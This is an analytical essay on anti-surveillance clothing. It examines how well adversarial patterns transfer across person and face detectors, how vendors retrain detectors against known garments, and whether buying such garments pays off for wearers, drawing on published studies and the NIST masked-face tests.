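A person with one coat also gains nothing by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to wear it, because a detector retrained to find people in the coat will normally find them in ordinary clothes as well.

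## Does a garment work on detectors it was not designed for?

The ensemble clothes that Zhang and colleagues made beat nine defences, but all nine protected the same detector. A wearer seldom knows which detector a camera runs, and the operator may replace it next year for reasons unrelated to clothing. A garment's usefulness therefore depends heavily on transfer, which is how well a pattern designed against one detector works on others. If patterns transfer badly, the operator wins without having to respond to them or even notice them.

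This is the first question on which the two sides disagree. People who think a fixed garment loses expect it to fail on later models, as Fawkes did on newer face recognisers. The other side, which thinks evasion favours the wearer, can point to patterns that fool detectors their designers never used.

### Designs that expired

CV Dazzle is a set of hairstyles and make-up that the artist Adam Harvey began in 2010 as a master's thesis. He designed it to evade the Viola-Jones face detector, which puts each part of an image through 20 to 25 stages of checks for the light and dark areas typical of a face, such as the shadows around the eyes. Make-up and hair can make the light areas dark and the dark areas light. In *CV Dazzle*, Harvey reports testing five looks on four standard versions of the detector, which found the face in only one of the 20 combinations. The tests used still photographs,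 with the model lit and posed much as for a passport photo.

According to Harvey, security systems moved from Viola-Jones to neural networks between about 2013 and 2016, and he has advised against using any of the five looks since 2016. The fifth dates from December 2013, so it worked for about three years at most. His dates are approximate, but he has little reason to understate how long his own work lasted. The industry presumably switched because neural networks found faces more reliably, and defeating the make-up was a side effect.

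A wearer can wash off make-up and try another design. Harvey describes CV Dazzle as a technique rather than a fixed pattern, and in 2020 he produced two new looks aimed at neural networks. The wearer can't change a printed fabric this way. HyperFace, Harvey's textile print of false faces, gives a detector decoys that score higher than the real face. It also targeted Viola-Jones, but it launched in January 2017, when by his own dates security systems had probably stopped using that detector. Harvey writes in *HyperFace* that the fabric never went on sale because "its value as camouflage was temporary and has now passed".

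He adds that one pattern could once work everywhere because every system relied on the same detector, but that cameras now run many different ones. Relying on one detector also meant that a single change of technology ended the protection everywhere. Now a garment may fail on some detectors from the first day and keep working on others for years.

Rachele Didero, who co-founded Cap_able, makes a similar concession about its knitwear. In The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*, she says it is "just not possible" for the garments to protect people forever. Her co-founder, Federica Busani, expects the knitwear itself to last a lifetime, so it will long outlast its usefulness as camouflage. The company developed its patterns with YOLOv7 and can't test them on proprietary software, so it doesn't know how many surveillance systems they fool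 even now. It is also working on garments it could update after sale, which would free the wearer from her commitment, but it had not managed to make one at the time of the interview.

### Transfer between detectors

Recent papers usually test a pattern on several detectors. *AdvTiles* did so with computer-generated images of a person in camouflage. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) designed clothing patterns for cameras mounted high above the street, whose downward view distorts the print. In physical tests, the clothes evaded YOLOv5 in 74.8% of cases. The table shows how both papers' patterns performed on their target detector and on others.

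| Paper | Designed against | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTiles | YOLOv5 | YOLOv5 (the target) | 97.5% |
| AdvTiles | YOLOv8 | YOLOv5 (older) | 75.8% |
| AdvTiles | YOLOv8 | YOLO26 (newer) | 63.2% |
| AdvTiles | YOLOv8 | FCOS (different design) | 97.2% |
| AdvSerial | YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 (older) | 87% |
| AdvSerial | YOLO detectors | Faster R-CNN (different design) | 4–30% |
| AdvSerial | YOLO detectors | a transformer detector (different design) | 16–62% |

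Many recent detectors use a transformer, a neural network that relates every part of an image to every other part. The results for detectors of a different design range from 4% to 97%, so a pattern's success against one YOLO version is a poor guide to how well it will work against a camera that runs something else. The paper also singles out the AdvTiles figures as good examples of transfer.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that patterns made for YOLO detectors also worked on Faster R-CNN, and vice versa, in two collections of photographs. This conflicts with the results from Huang and colleagues, whose steep camera angle may have made the task harder. Results agree more within the YOLO family. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested camouflage prints on several YOLO detectors and found that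 average precision fell by a mean of about 0.37 relative to reference patterns.

Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison, *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*. They computed ten patterns against each of 28 detectors and pasted all 280 onto people in photographs. The large versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, the most recent detectors in the test, were the hardest to fool with patterns made for other families. Patterns made for the YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 families also transferred best to the other detectors. Within a family, patterns made for larger detectors generally transferred better than those made for smaller ones.

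This is a problem for someone who already owns a garment. A designer can target the newest detector and get a pattern that also works on older ones, but a garment worn for years will increasingly face detectors newer than the one it was designed for.

### From older detectors to newer ones

An early failure was the cardboard pattern of 2019, which hid a person from YOLOv2 but did not transfer well to YOLOv3. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) attributes this to YOLOv3's better detection of small objects and its ability to give one object several labels. YOLOv3 came out in 2018, before the pattern, so it cannot have been built in response.

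*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of old patterns on later detectors. The researchers put 13 published patterns for hiding people, including the T-shirt of 2020, onto pedestrians in a driving simulator and tested them on 48 detectors, using the same weather, light, distances and camera angles for every pattern. Most patterns reduced the share of pedestrians that a detector found by less than 20%, although the original papers had reported much better results.

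Lian and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Many of the 48 detectors are more robust than the ones the patterns targeted, and the simulated conditions were more varied than those in the original tests. Their results don't show how much each reason contributed. Patterns for hiding cars did much better in the same simulator, with some above 70%, probably because their designers had allowed for the car's three-dimensional shape. Most of the patterns for people were flat patches, but the most effective one, AdvTexture, repeats its design across the clothing.

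*AdvTiles* provides more evidence that coverage matters. In its tests, the 2019 cardboard pattern evaded YOLOv5 in 12.6% of images when it was put on the clothing as a single patch, about the same as random camouflage (12.8%). When the pattern was repeated over the whole outfit, it succeeded in 62.1%. An old patch's low score may therefore be due more to its size than to progress in detectors.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports that patterns computed against older detectors, including YOLOv2 to YOLOv5, still worked on YOLOv8, YOLO11 and RT-DETR2, a recent transformer detector. In some cases, however, the newer detector found the person but drew several broken boxes.

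### Designing against several detectors at once

A designer who can't predict the next detector can try to find a pattern that fools many existing ones. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, tested this with clothes meant to evade visible-light and thermal detection at the same time. Three of their four target detectors, all from 2022, combine the visible-light and thermal images at an early, middle or late stage of the analysis. The fourth, YOLO11 from 2024, analyses each image separately. They made one design against each target and one against all four, then also tested the designs on four other detectors.

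The table gives success rates in simulation, in per cent. The last column averages the published results for the four unseen detectors.

| Designed against | Early (2022) | Middle (2022) | Late (2022) | YOLO11 (2024) | Four unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100.0 | 99.0 | 11.2 | 1.0 | 77.0 |
| Middle | 81.8 | 100.0 | 39.0 | 0.4 | 79.9 |
| Late | 92.8 | 94.6 | 99.8 | 0.8 | 87.8 |
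| YOLO11 | 61.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
| All four | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 91.9 |

On the unseen detectors, the joint design beat the average single-target design by 13 percentage points and the best one by only 4. Its most striking improvement was on YOLO11, where it scored 96.2% and the designs for the 2022 detectors scored 1% or less, but this isn't transfer because YOLO11 was one of its targets.

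The unseen detectors also date from 2016 to 2020, so they are all older than the targets. For a garment that has to last, the more relevant test would be to design it against the three 2022 detectors together and then try it on YOLO11. Zhu and colleagues' table doesn't include this test, but the single-target results are discouraging. The YOLO11 design scored between 38% and 86% on the older targets, but none of the designs made for those targets scored above 1% on YOLO11. Age may not fully explain this, since YOLO11 also handles the two pictures differently.

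Success rates were also lower in physical tests. Five volunteers wore clothes made for each target, and the detectors missed them in 61% to 79% of image pairs. The detectors also missed people in ordinary clothes in 9% to 20% of pairs, so the pattern doesn't account for all of the misses.

A garment designed against detectors that have already adapted may also work less well on ordinary ones. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* tested patterns from successive rounds of retraining against 21 ordinary detectors, from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. In some versions of the experiment, patterns from later rounds tended to be less effective, possibly because the retrained detectors they targeted had become less like ordinary ones.

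Designing against several detectors is still clearly worthwhile for a wearer who passes many different cameras, because it covers every detector in the set. The evidence that it slows the garment's loss of effectiveness over time is much weaker.

### Products and disguises in front of cameras

Few people have tested garments that are on sale. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a journalist set up an Imou home security camera to send a phone alert whenever it detected a person, then walked past it in ordinary clothes and in each product. The camera sent no alert when she wore any of the four products from Yelo Pomelo or any garment from AntiAI Clothing. It did send one when she wore glasses designed to defeat facial recognition, as expected, because glasses cover so little of the body.

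This is a small test, with one person and one camera, and the review doesn't give the number of times she walked past in each garment or a separate camera result for Cap_able, whose clothes were also among the products. But the journalist recorded whether the system raised an alert during a whole walk, which matters more to a wearer than the frame counts in most research papers. The test also shows that these patterns can sometimes fool a commercial product whose software their designers may never have seen.

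The same garments failed against a second program, which the journalist trained with one of Google's online tools to recognise human poses from a webcam. Pose estimation finds a person by locating body parts such as shoulders, elbows and knees. An operator who used it alongside an ordinary detector might find people in these clothes without retraining the detector, though a webcam demonstration isn't evidence that it would work across a crowded station.

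NtechLab's success with Cap_able's own demonstration video is another case in which a pattern was tested on software it wasn't designed for. The company's spokesman told Biometric Update that recognition algorithms all work differently, so it is difficult to design clothes that evade several at once. The table from Zhu and colleagues partly supports him, since designs for one detector often failed on another, but the joint design worked against all four detectors it was designed for. NtechLab's results concern faces, so they don't show whether a person detector would have found the wearers' bodies.

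The best evidence on whether disguises still work against newer software comes from a study of face disguises. Petrelli and colleagues filmed 39 people walking towards a camera, as if at an access gate. They analysed the videos with recognition software available in December 2022. In January 2024 they ran the same videos through three newer models, so any change in the results came from the software.

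The disguises included snoods (tubes of fabric pulled up over the face) printed with lines, blobs or crosses. The table shows the percentage of the 22 white participants whom the software recognised. The first two columns of results use whichever set-up did best for each disguise. The last two use a single newer set-up, first with only the 39 participants' faces on file and then with a database enlarged to about 3,000 people.

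| Disguise | Older software, best set-up | Newer software, best set-up | One newer set-up, 39 faces | Same set-up, about 3,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| snood with lines | 18 | 76 | 62 | 20 |
| snood with blobs | 33 | 90 | 71 | 30 |
| snood with crosses | 48 | 95 | 95 | 68 |
| goggles | 40 | 68 | 50 | 24 |
| hat lighting up the face | 55 | 45 | 32 | 24 |

The snoods lost most of their effect in about a year, although nobody had designed the new software to defeat them. The line pattern also became less effective for the Indian and Nigerian participants. Recognition rose from 33% to 100% among the nine Indian participants and from 25% to 62% among the eight Nigerian ones, but these groups are very small. The lit hat worked slightly better against the newer software when white participants wore it.

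The most successful of the new models was QMagFace, which its developers built for difficult pictures, such as faces at an angle. An operator who chose a different upgrade would have gained less. Picking the best set-up for each disguise also overstates the software's performance, because a real operator has to choose one before knowing what people will wear.

The larger database restored much of the protection, probably because a few visible features are enough to tell 39 people apart but not thousands. Petrelli and colleagues don't report the older software's results with the larger database, so the software's improvement from 2022 to 2024 could be larger or smaller for an operator with a long list of faces. They used free software and a good streaming camera rather than commercial products and CCTV. Their snoods physically hide facial features, while a patterned shirt leaves the body's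 shape in view, so protection against person detectors may decline at a different rate.

The experiment also tests what stored footage can reveal. The participants' disguises had defeated the software available at the time, but a later model recognised many of the participants in the old recordings.

### When an upgrade does the operator's work

Detector upgrades that aren't aimed at a design can account for all of its loss of effect, as they seem to have done for CV Dazzle, but the loss isn't steady. The *AdvTiles* pattern for YOLOv8 was less effective on an older detector than such patterns are on the detector they target, and it lost only another 13 points on YOLO26, which is three years newer than YOLOv8. A garment may therefore keep much of its effect against a new version of the same kind of detector. But a switch to a different kind can remove nearly all of the effect at once, although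 some patterns still work.

The success rate that remains on an unfamiliar detector may still be too low to hide the wearer. If frames were independent, the chance that a detector would miss the wearer in ten consecutive frames would be 78% at a success rate of 97.5%, but only about 1% at 63.2%, the rate on YOLO26. The true drop is probably smaller because frames are not independent, but a transfer rate that looks respectable in a paper can still mean that the wearer is detected on most outings.

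In the worked example of the garment game, the wearer needs 75 good outings to earn back the shirt's price. If a detector upgrade leaves the shirt with two-thirds of its effect, she gains 2 instead of 4 on each later outing, and she still breaks even if the upgrade comes after 50 outings. If the upgrade leaves a third or less, the shirt is no longer worth the discomfort, so she needs all 75 good outings before the upgrade.

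The operator in that example retrains its detector only if there are at least 286 wearers, but an upgrade it was going to buy anyway can end the garment's protection even if only one person wears it.

The prospect of an upgrade can also help wearers. If 350 people wear the design, the operator would normally retrain, and each wearer would lose 180. But suppose the operator expects a new detector after 80 outings that will happen to defeat the pattern. Retraining would then be useful only from outing 30 to outing 80 and would save 43,750, which is less than it costs. The operator does better to wait, and each wearer ends up 20 ahead.

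## Can a detector be retrained against a known garment, and at what cost?

An operator can have its vendor retrain the detector against a known garment instead of waiting for an upgrade that happens to defeat it. In experiments, retraining works well against existing patterns but much less well against patterns designed afterwards. The first result gives some support to people who think a fixed garment loses, who tend to assume that retraining is cheap and reliable. The second gives some support to those who think evasion favours the wearer, because they expect a new pattern to beat the retrained detector too.

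### From a garment to a new detector

For targeted retraining, the vendor first needs the garment, which it can buy, or photographs of it if it isn't on sale. The vendor then needs many pictures of people wearing the garment, and the cheapest way to get them is to draw the pattern onto people in photographs it already has. It knows where each person is in these photographs, so nobody has to mark their positions again.

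A flat copy of the pattern imitates cloth poorly. Clothing designers handle the same problem by dressing a computer model of a person and placing it at different angles in front of background photographs. Zhang and colleagues also shifted their patterns at random, over a range of a tenth of the pattern's size, because a shirt sits differently on different bodies. A vendor can use these methods and also film a few people wearing the real garment.

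The vendor then fine-tunes the existing detector, which means continuing to train it instead of starting again. The training set mixes pictures of wearers with ordinary ones so that the detector doesn't get worse at finding everyone else. Engineers test it on new pictures of people in the garment and of people in ordinary clothes. If it passes, the vendor ships it to customers.

### Why one pattern is easier than all patterns

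A general defence has to cope with anything a designer might print, so adversarial training searches for the most harmful pattern at every step. The "loss" is a number that measures how wrong the detector's boxes are. Adversarial training looks for the detector settings θ that minimise

average over pictures of [ max over patterns δ of loss(θ, picture with δ) ]

For a garment with a known pattern *P*, the maximum disappears, and the vendor only has to minimise

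average over pictures of loss(θ, picture with *P*)

The vendor still has to cover many folds, distances and kinds of light, but not having to search for a patch design and placement saves computation. Li and colleagues calculate that one older form of adversarial training would need *n* · (*t* + *k*) passes through a detector for each training step, where *n* is the number of objects in the picture, *t* the number of steps spent placing a patch and *k* the number spent designing it. With five people and ten steps of each kind, that comes to 100 passes, compared with one for training on a fixed garment.

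### Teaching a detector to recognise patches

*Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021), an early experiment, comes close to targeted retraining, though it used flat patches and the outdated YOLOv2. It added a "patch" category to the detector's existing ones, such as person, dog and bicycle. YOLOv2 can find two overlapping objects, so it could draw one box around the patch and another around the person behind it.

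To get examples, the researchers designed patches against YOLOv2, retrained it on them, and designed new patches against the retrained detector. After three cycles they had 200 patches. They trained the new detector, Ad-YOLO, on 160 of these and kept 40 for testing. The table shows average precision for people, in per cent, on photographs outside the training set.

| Test | YOLOv2 | Ad-YOLO |
|---|---|---|
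| No patches | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Patches used in training | – | 78.7 |
| Patches kept back | – | 77.8 |
| Fresh patches designed against the detector being tested | 33.9 | 80.3 |

A patch designed for YOLOv2 cut that detector's average precision to 34%, while Ad-YOLO's stayed near 78% against patches of the same kind. Ad-YOLO did almost as well on patches it had not been trained on, but these may not have differed much from the training patches, because all 200 came from the same procedure and those designed against the same model looked much alike.

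The last row is harder to believe, because patches designed to beat Ad-YOLO did less damage than patches that existed before it. This suggests that the design method failed to find Ad-YOLO's weaknesses. Li and colleagues later rebuilt the defence on Faster R-CNN and designed new patches and clothing patterns against it. The patches cut its average precision to 39.0%, hardly better than the plain detector's 37.3%, and two kinds of clothing pattern cut it to 0.5% and 0.2%. The change of detector may explain part of the difference, but an extra category doesn't guarantee protection against new designs.

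Ji and colleagues also tested the models from their three cycles, which had been trained on patches but without the extra category. Fresh patches cut these models' average precision to between 56% and 62%, well above 34% but far below the roughly 86% they scored on ordinary photographs.

The pattern itself could also reveal the wearer, because Ad-YOLO, using the extra category, detected the patches with an average precision of 83.9%.

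### Patterns that designers make afterwards

PBCAT, Li and colleagues' method, prepares a detector for patterns in general. During training, it places a square on about half the objects in each picture and divides the square into 64 cells. It fills the half of the cells where interference would disrupt the detector most, then adds faint noise to the whole picture. The training used about 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes and no adversarial clothing.

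The results for Faster R-CNN, given as average precision for people in per cent, show the difference between old and new patterns. Where a row has two figures, each is for a different published kind of pattern.

| Test | Plain detector | After PBCAT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Patches designed for the plain detector | 31.7 and 54.4 | 90.9 and 86.3 |
| Fresh patches designed for the detector being tested | 37.3 | 77.6 |
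| Fresh clothing patterns designed for the detector being tested | 0.2 and 0.3 | 60.2 and 56.4 |

The old patches lost most of their effect, although PBCAT's training had not included them. New patches were more effective, and new clothing patterns were much more so. Zhang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained detector on real clothes, and it likewise resisted the old design but not the one made to defeat it.

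The results also depend on the detector's design. After the same kind of training, the transformer detector DN-DETR scored 56.8% against one of the fresh clothing patterns but only 16.8% against the other. A designer who can study the retrained detector may therefore regain much of the effectiveness lost to retraining.

Training a detector on small patches may not protect it against a whole outfit. When Li and colleagues trained on square patches alone, without the noise or the selection of cells, average precision against new clothing patterns was below 2%. Larger patches didn't solve the problem. In one comparison, doubling the patch's width cut the score against one clothing pattern from 50.8% to 24.6%. The researchers suspect that large, strong patches hide too much of the object for the detector to learn from what remains. A vendor retraining against a known outfit should avoid much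 of this difficulty, because it can train on the actual print, with the wearer's head and hands in view.

### The vendor's one-off cost

Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight RTX 3090 graphics processors (GPUs), or 352 GPU-hours. DN-DETR took 384 GPU-hours, as did Ad-YOLO, which trained on four V100s for four days. At an assumed 5 dollars per GPU-hour, a high rate for such old hardware, each of these jobs would cost less than 2,000 dollars. Fine-tuning an existing detector on one garment should be cheaper.

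A vendor retraining a detector against a known garment can also skip most of the preparation, because the garment's designer has already done it. Ji and colleagues spent about 84 GPU-days preparing the models and patches they needed to train Ad-YOLO, and 16 on the training itself.

Computing is therefore a small part of the 50,000 assumed for retraining in the worked example of the garment game. Most of the rest would have to be engineers' time and testing, which neither team priced. If retraining actually cost 10,000, the operator in that example would retrain once there were 58 wearers instead of 286.

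Testing may be the hardest part to do cheaply. The Jedi defence did much worse against real clothes than its simulated results suggested, although Li and colleagues argue that tests on computer-generated pictures are enough because printing errors and changes in lighting weaken a pattern in the real world. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that many apparent improvements disappear when the camera, the distance or the type of garment changes. A careful vendor would film the real garment with several kinds of camera, which takes people and time rather than GPUs.

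General hardening would take more work for a vendor of YOLO-based software. Li and colleagues' method starts from a network that has already had adversarial training on a large collection of images, and they left YOLO out of their experiments because no such network was available for it. A vendor would first have to train one. The lack of such a network is less of an obstacle to targeted retraining, since Ji and colleagues trained YOLOv2 to resist their patches without one.

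### Errors about everyone else

Retraining can also make a detector less accurate on ordinary photographs. Average precision fell by 1.2 points for Ad-YOLO and 0.8 points for Faster R-CNN after PBCAT. But on computer-generated scenes without adversarial clothing, PBCAT raised average precision from 86.4% to 92.5%.

Even a tiny loss of accuracy on people in ordinary clothes can matter, because they vastly outnumber wearers. Suppose one passer-by in 10,000 wears the shirt, and retraining lowers the chance that the detector misses her by 50 percentage points, as in the worked example. Retraining then prevents, on average, one miss for every 20,000 passers-by. If the new detector also misses one more person in ordinary clothes for every 20,000 passers-by, the total number of misses stays the same.

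A vendor's tests could easily miss a change that small. Average precision reflects both missed people and false alarms, so a one-point fall could come from either. An operator may accept the loss if it cares more about people who try to avoid detection than about ordinary shoppers. It could also keep the old detector running beside the new one.

### Each operator's cost of updating

The vendor retrains the detector once, but each operator has to install the update. If detection runs on a central server, one installation may cover hundreds of cameras. If it runs inside the cameras, the operator has to update each camera, and some may be too old to run the new model. A cautious operator will also test the update on its own footage before relying on it.

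Sharing the vendor's work among customers doesn't reduce these updating costs. Suppose that in the worked example each operator pays 5,000 to install and check the new detector, on top of the 50,000 for retraining. An operator that commissions the retraining alone needs 315 wearers to justify the total cost. If 100 operators share the retraining cost, each pays 500 for retraining and 5,000 for updating, and 32 wearers are enough.

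If the retrained detector comes as part of a routine update, the operator would have paid for installation anyway. The extra cost falls to 500, and three wearers are enough to make retraining worthwhile. A vendor that ships regular updates can therefore respond to designs worn by too few people to justify a special update.

### How fast vendors adapted to face masks

The response delay includes more than a few days of computing, because the vendor also has to notice the problem, decide to act, and test and deliver the result. The spread of face masks in 2020 shows how long some of these steps take, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was already running a continuous test of face recognition software. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same photographs.

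Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before mid-March 2020. Each algorithm compared a photograph taken at the US border with an earlier one from the same person's immigration application. The researchers drew masks onto the border photographs by computer and counted an error when an algorithm failed to match two pictures of the same person. They set the threshold for a match so that each algorithm would wrongly match one pair of strangers in 100,000.

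The most accurate algorithms failed on about 0.3% of bare faces and about 5% of faces in the largest mask. Many did far worse, and some that failed on less than 1% of bare faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones.

In November 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms that had arrived since mid-March. The table compares six developers' versions from before and after mid-March. The error rates are percentages, and the masked figures are for a wide, light-blue mask that covers part of the nose.

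| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | Masked error, earlier | Masked error, later | Bare-face error, earlier | Bare-face error, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | October 2019 | July 2020 | 64.7 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Tevian | September 2019 | September 2020 | 50.4 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| iQIYI | June 2019 | July 2020 | 28.7 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Dahua | December 2019 | August 2020 | 17.8 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
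| Neurotechnology | January 2020 | July 2020 | 34.5 | 17.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Chunghwa Telecom | December 2019 | June 2020 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Idemia submitted its much better version less than four months after mid-March. None of the six became less accurate on bare faces, although the new versions probably contained other improvements that could have hidden a loss. Ngan and colleagues describe one way for software to handle both masked and bare faces. It first checks for a mask and, if it finds one, compares only the area around the eyes. Ad-YOLO's patch category similarly lets the software recognise the obstruction itself.

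These developers are not typical. The median error rate on masked faces was only about 25% lower among the newer algorithms than among the older ones. One developer, Rank One, submitted a version in June 2020 that failed on 34.5% of masked faces and a version in November that failed on 54.5%.

The two best results with this mask came from algorithms that predate the pandemic. Deepglint's, from November 2019, failed on 2.4% of masked faces, and Paravision's, from December 2019, on 2.8%. NtechLab, whose software found the faces in Cap_able's video, submitted an algorithm in January 2020 that failed on 6.4%. An operator using one of these products had little need to wait for a response, but a customer of another vendor could still have had a serious problem in November.

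The recovery was also incomplete. *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) estimates that masks set face recognition back two to three years.

### From a submitted algorithm to a working camera

NIST's dates are when developers submitted their software. Developers may have had it working some time earlier, and the dates don't show when customers received it. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* notes that a submission doesn't indicate whether the algorithm is in a commercial product or whether its developer designed it for masks. NIST had also invited developers to send software that could handle masks, which may have hurried some of them.

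Tests with real masks show another source of delay. In 2020, the US Department of Homeland Security tested combinations of cameras and recognition software on 582 volunteers. The median system identified about 77% of people in masks and the best identified 96%, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*. Some failures happened before the software had an image to analyse. Defense Daily reports that the median camera system failed to photograph 14% of masked people, compared with 6% of unmasked people.

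Both the cameras and the software improved in the following year's test. But three-quarters of the remaining errors still occurred during image capture, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. A vendor that fixes only its recognition software can leave most errors in place.

### What the mask episode implies for shirts

Vendors had far more reason to respond to masks than they would have to respond to a patterned shirt. Millions of people wore masks, and customers wanted their existing systems to work again. The people being scanned often wanted to be recognised too, since a traveller at a border gate gains nothing by going unrecognised. Vendors might take much longer to respond to a shirt with a few hundred wearers, or never respond at all.

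Masks were the harder technical problem, however. The largest one in NIST's tests hid about 70% of the face, and training can't recover what the camera didn't record. A patterned shirt leaves the outline of the body in view, and the vendor can train on the exact print. NIST's masks were all plain, so its results don't show how vendors would have handled patterned masks, including those advertised as a defence against face recognition.

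Idemia's improvement still gives a rough idea of how a fast response would affect a wearer. It was submitted in July, about 16 weeks after mid-March. In that time, someone who wore the worked example's shirt five days a week would get 80 outings, slightly more than the 75 needed to earn back its price. Someone who wore it once a week would get only 16 and lose 236. Both would have some extra time while the update was delivered to the cameras.

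The training runs for PBCAT and Ad-YOLO took between two and four days, so most of a 16-week delay would be spent on other work. A vendor that already had a routine for buying new garments, adding them to its training pictures and testing the result could be much faster without any advance in the technology.

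## What wearers pay, and whether the operator has reason to respond

A vendor that can retrain its detector within weeks may still have no reason to do so. In the garment model, whether it has a reason depends on how many people wear the pattern and how much the operator loses by missing them. The worked example used invented figures for both, and for the price of the garment. Published prices and sales figures can replace some of these, but nobody seems to have published what a missed person costs an operator or what retraining costs a vendor, so those values are still assumptions.

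### Prices

Cap_able's knitwear cost 300 to 500 dollars apiece when The New York Sun interviewed its founders. Mozilla Foundation found prices from 8 dollars for a medical mask by AntiAI Clothing to 770 dollars for Cap_able's most expensive garment.

In Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right*, Didero says that fair pay and traceable materials make Cap_able's clothes more expensive, so part of the price is unrelated to defeating cameras. The company also had to knit its early designs for them to work. It has since adapted its patterns to lighter, printed cloth, and in July 2025 it offered the first 100 of a cheaper T-shirt. Vargas (2026), in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, reports that such clothes are becoming affordable for ordinary buyers.

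Didero says that changing the algorithm behind the patterns takes "a lot of computational power, time, and money". That is a lot for a company with six people and few customers. If a new pattern cost $20,000, the figure used in the garment model, 100 buyers would each have to pay $200 to cover it, before any manufacturing costs.

The table shows how many outings it takes to earn back each price if the wearer gains 4 dollars per outing, the figure assumed in the worked example. The cheap shirt's price is a round number from *Can a Shirt Really Confuse a Flock Camera?* (2026) by DeFlock The USA, a group that campaigns against number-plate cameras.

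| Garment | Price in dollars | Outings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap printed shirt | 30 | 8 |
| Cap_able, lower end | 300 | 75 |
| Cap_able, upper end | 500 | 125 |
| Cap_able, most expensive | 770 | 193 |

Someone who wore the garment five days a week would have had 80 outings before Idemia submitted its improved algorithm for masked faces. With that response time, she would come out 20 dollars ahead on a 300-dollar garment and 180 dollars behind on a 500-dollar one. The 30-dollar shirt would pay for itself even if the vendor responded in two weeks. Falling prices therefore help the wearer as much as a slow vendor does, but they also bring in more wearers, which gives the operator more reason to act.

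### Heat, coverage and attention

The worked example sets the wearer's cost for discomfort and stares at 2 dollars per outing, which may be too low. According to Cone Magazine, Cap_able's clothes protect from every side only when the camera sees the whole body, and a camera that sees only the face can still recognise the wearer. The New York Sun says a coat works better than a hat or scarf in shadows and changing light. Better protection therefore requires more fabric, which is uncomfortable in hot weather. Another label, Adversarial Apparel, advertises its *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts* as made for hot weather, but a T-shirt covers less of the body than a coat.

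The patterns also attract attention. Didero says, "I'm invisible to AI, but I'm so visible to other people". A store detective will notice a shirt like that, and a witness will remember it. Covering the face can be worse. Cone Magazine reports that officers surrounded and fined a man who covered his face near police face recognition cameras in London in January 2019.

Even a pattern that works can hurt its wearer. Koebler describes the police cameras at Kottbusser Tor as a type that can raise an alert when someone is lying on the ground. People who sleep in the station have good reason to dislike such alerts, but someone who collapses there in a patterned shirt might want one.

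Some buyers wear the clothes mainly for the attention. Vargas thinks they work better as a statement about privacy than as protection, and Cap_able's founders care about the message as much as the camouflage. Suppose a buyer of the 300-dollar garment in the worked example values the pleasure of wearing it at 3 dollars per outing. Even if the pattern never fools a camera, she breaks even over 100 outings. If it works until the operator retrains, she comes out 250 dollars ahead. Sales to people like her are very weak evidence that a pattern works, and they will continue long after it stops working.

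### Trusting a garment that no longer works

In the worked example, a wearer who doesn't realise that the operator has retrained loses 1 dollar per outing, assuming she would have gone to the same places without the shirt. The loss is much larger if she goes somewhere she would otherwise have avoided because she trusts the shirt to work.

Suppose going to a demonstration is worth 100 dollars to a wearer and being detected there would cost her 200. If she wears plain clothes, the cameras detect her 95% of the time, so she would lose 90 dollars on average by going, and she stays at home. A working shirt cuts the chance of detection to 35%, so she gains 28 dollars on average after subtracting 2 for discomfort. Once the operator has retrained its detector, the chance rises to 85% and she loses 72 dollars on average. Going makes sense only if she is at least 72% sure the shirt still works, and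 she has almost no way of checking.

Schneier worries that people will make this mistake. DeFlock The USA opposes the cameras but warns readers that such shirts could give them a false sense of security. Sellers have made similar admissions. Daniel Preuß of the German label Urban Privacy accepts in Ynetnews' *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (2026) that no garment can guarantee immunity. Busani told The New York Sun that Cap_able could ship an order to China but that China is "definitely not the market" it is aiming at.

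The people with the most to lose from detection are also the most likely to pay $500 for a sweater, and they are harmed most if it stops working.

### noRecognition

Bill Swearingen, a security professional, has tried harder than most to make retraining not worthwhile with his clothing line, noRecognition. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes his system, which tests and alters patterns automatically.

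By August 2026, Swearingen had run 31.7 million of these tests, according to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). He had been working on the project for about a year, which works out to roughly one test per second. The system now produces new patterns every minute. Most of the cost is in building the system, and each additional pattern costs very little.

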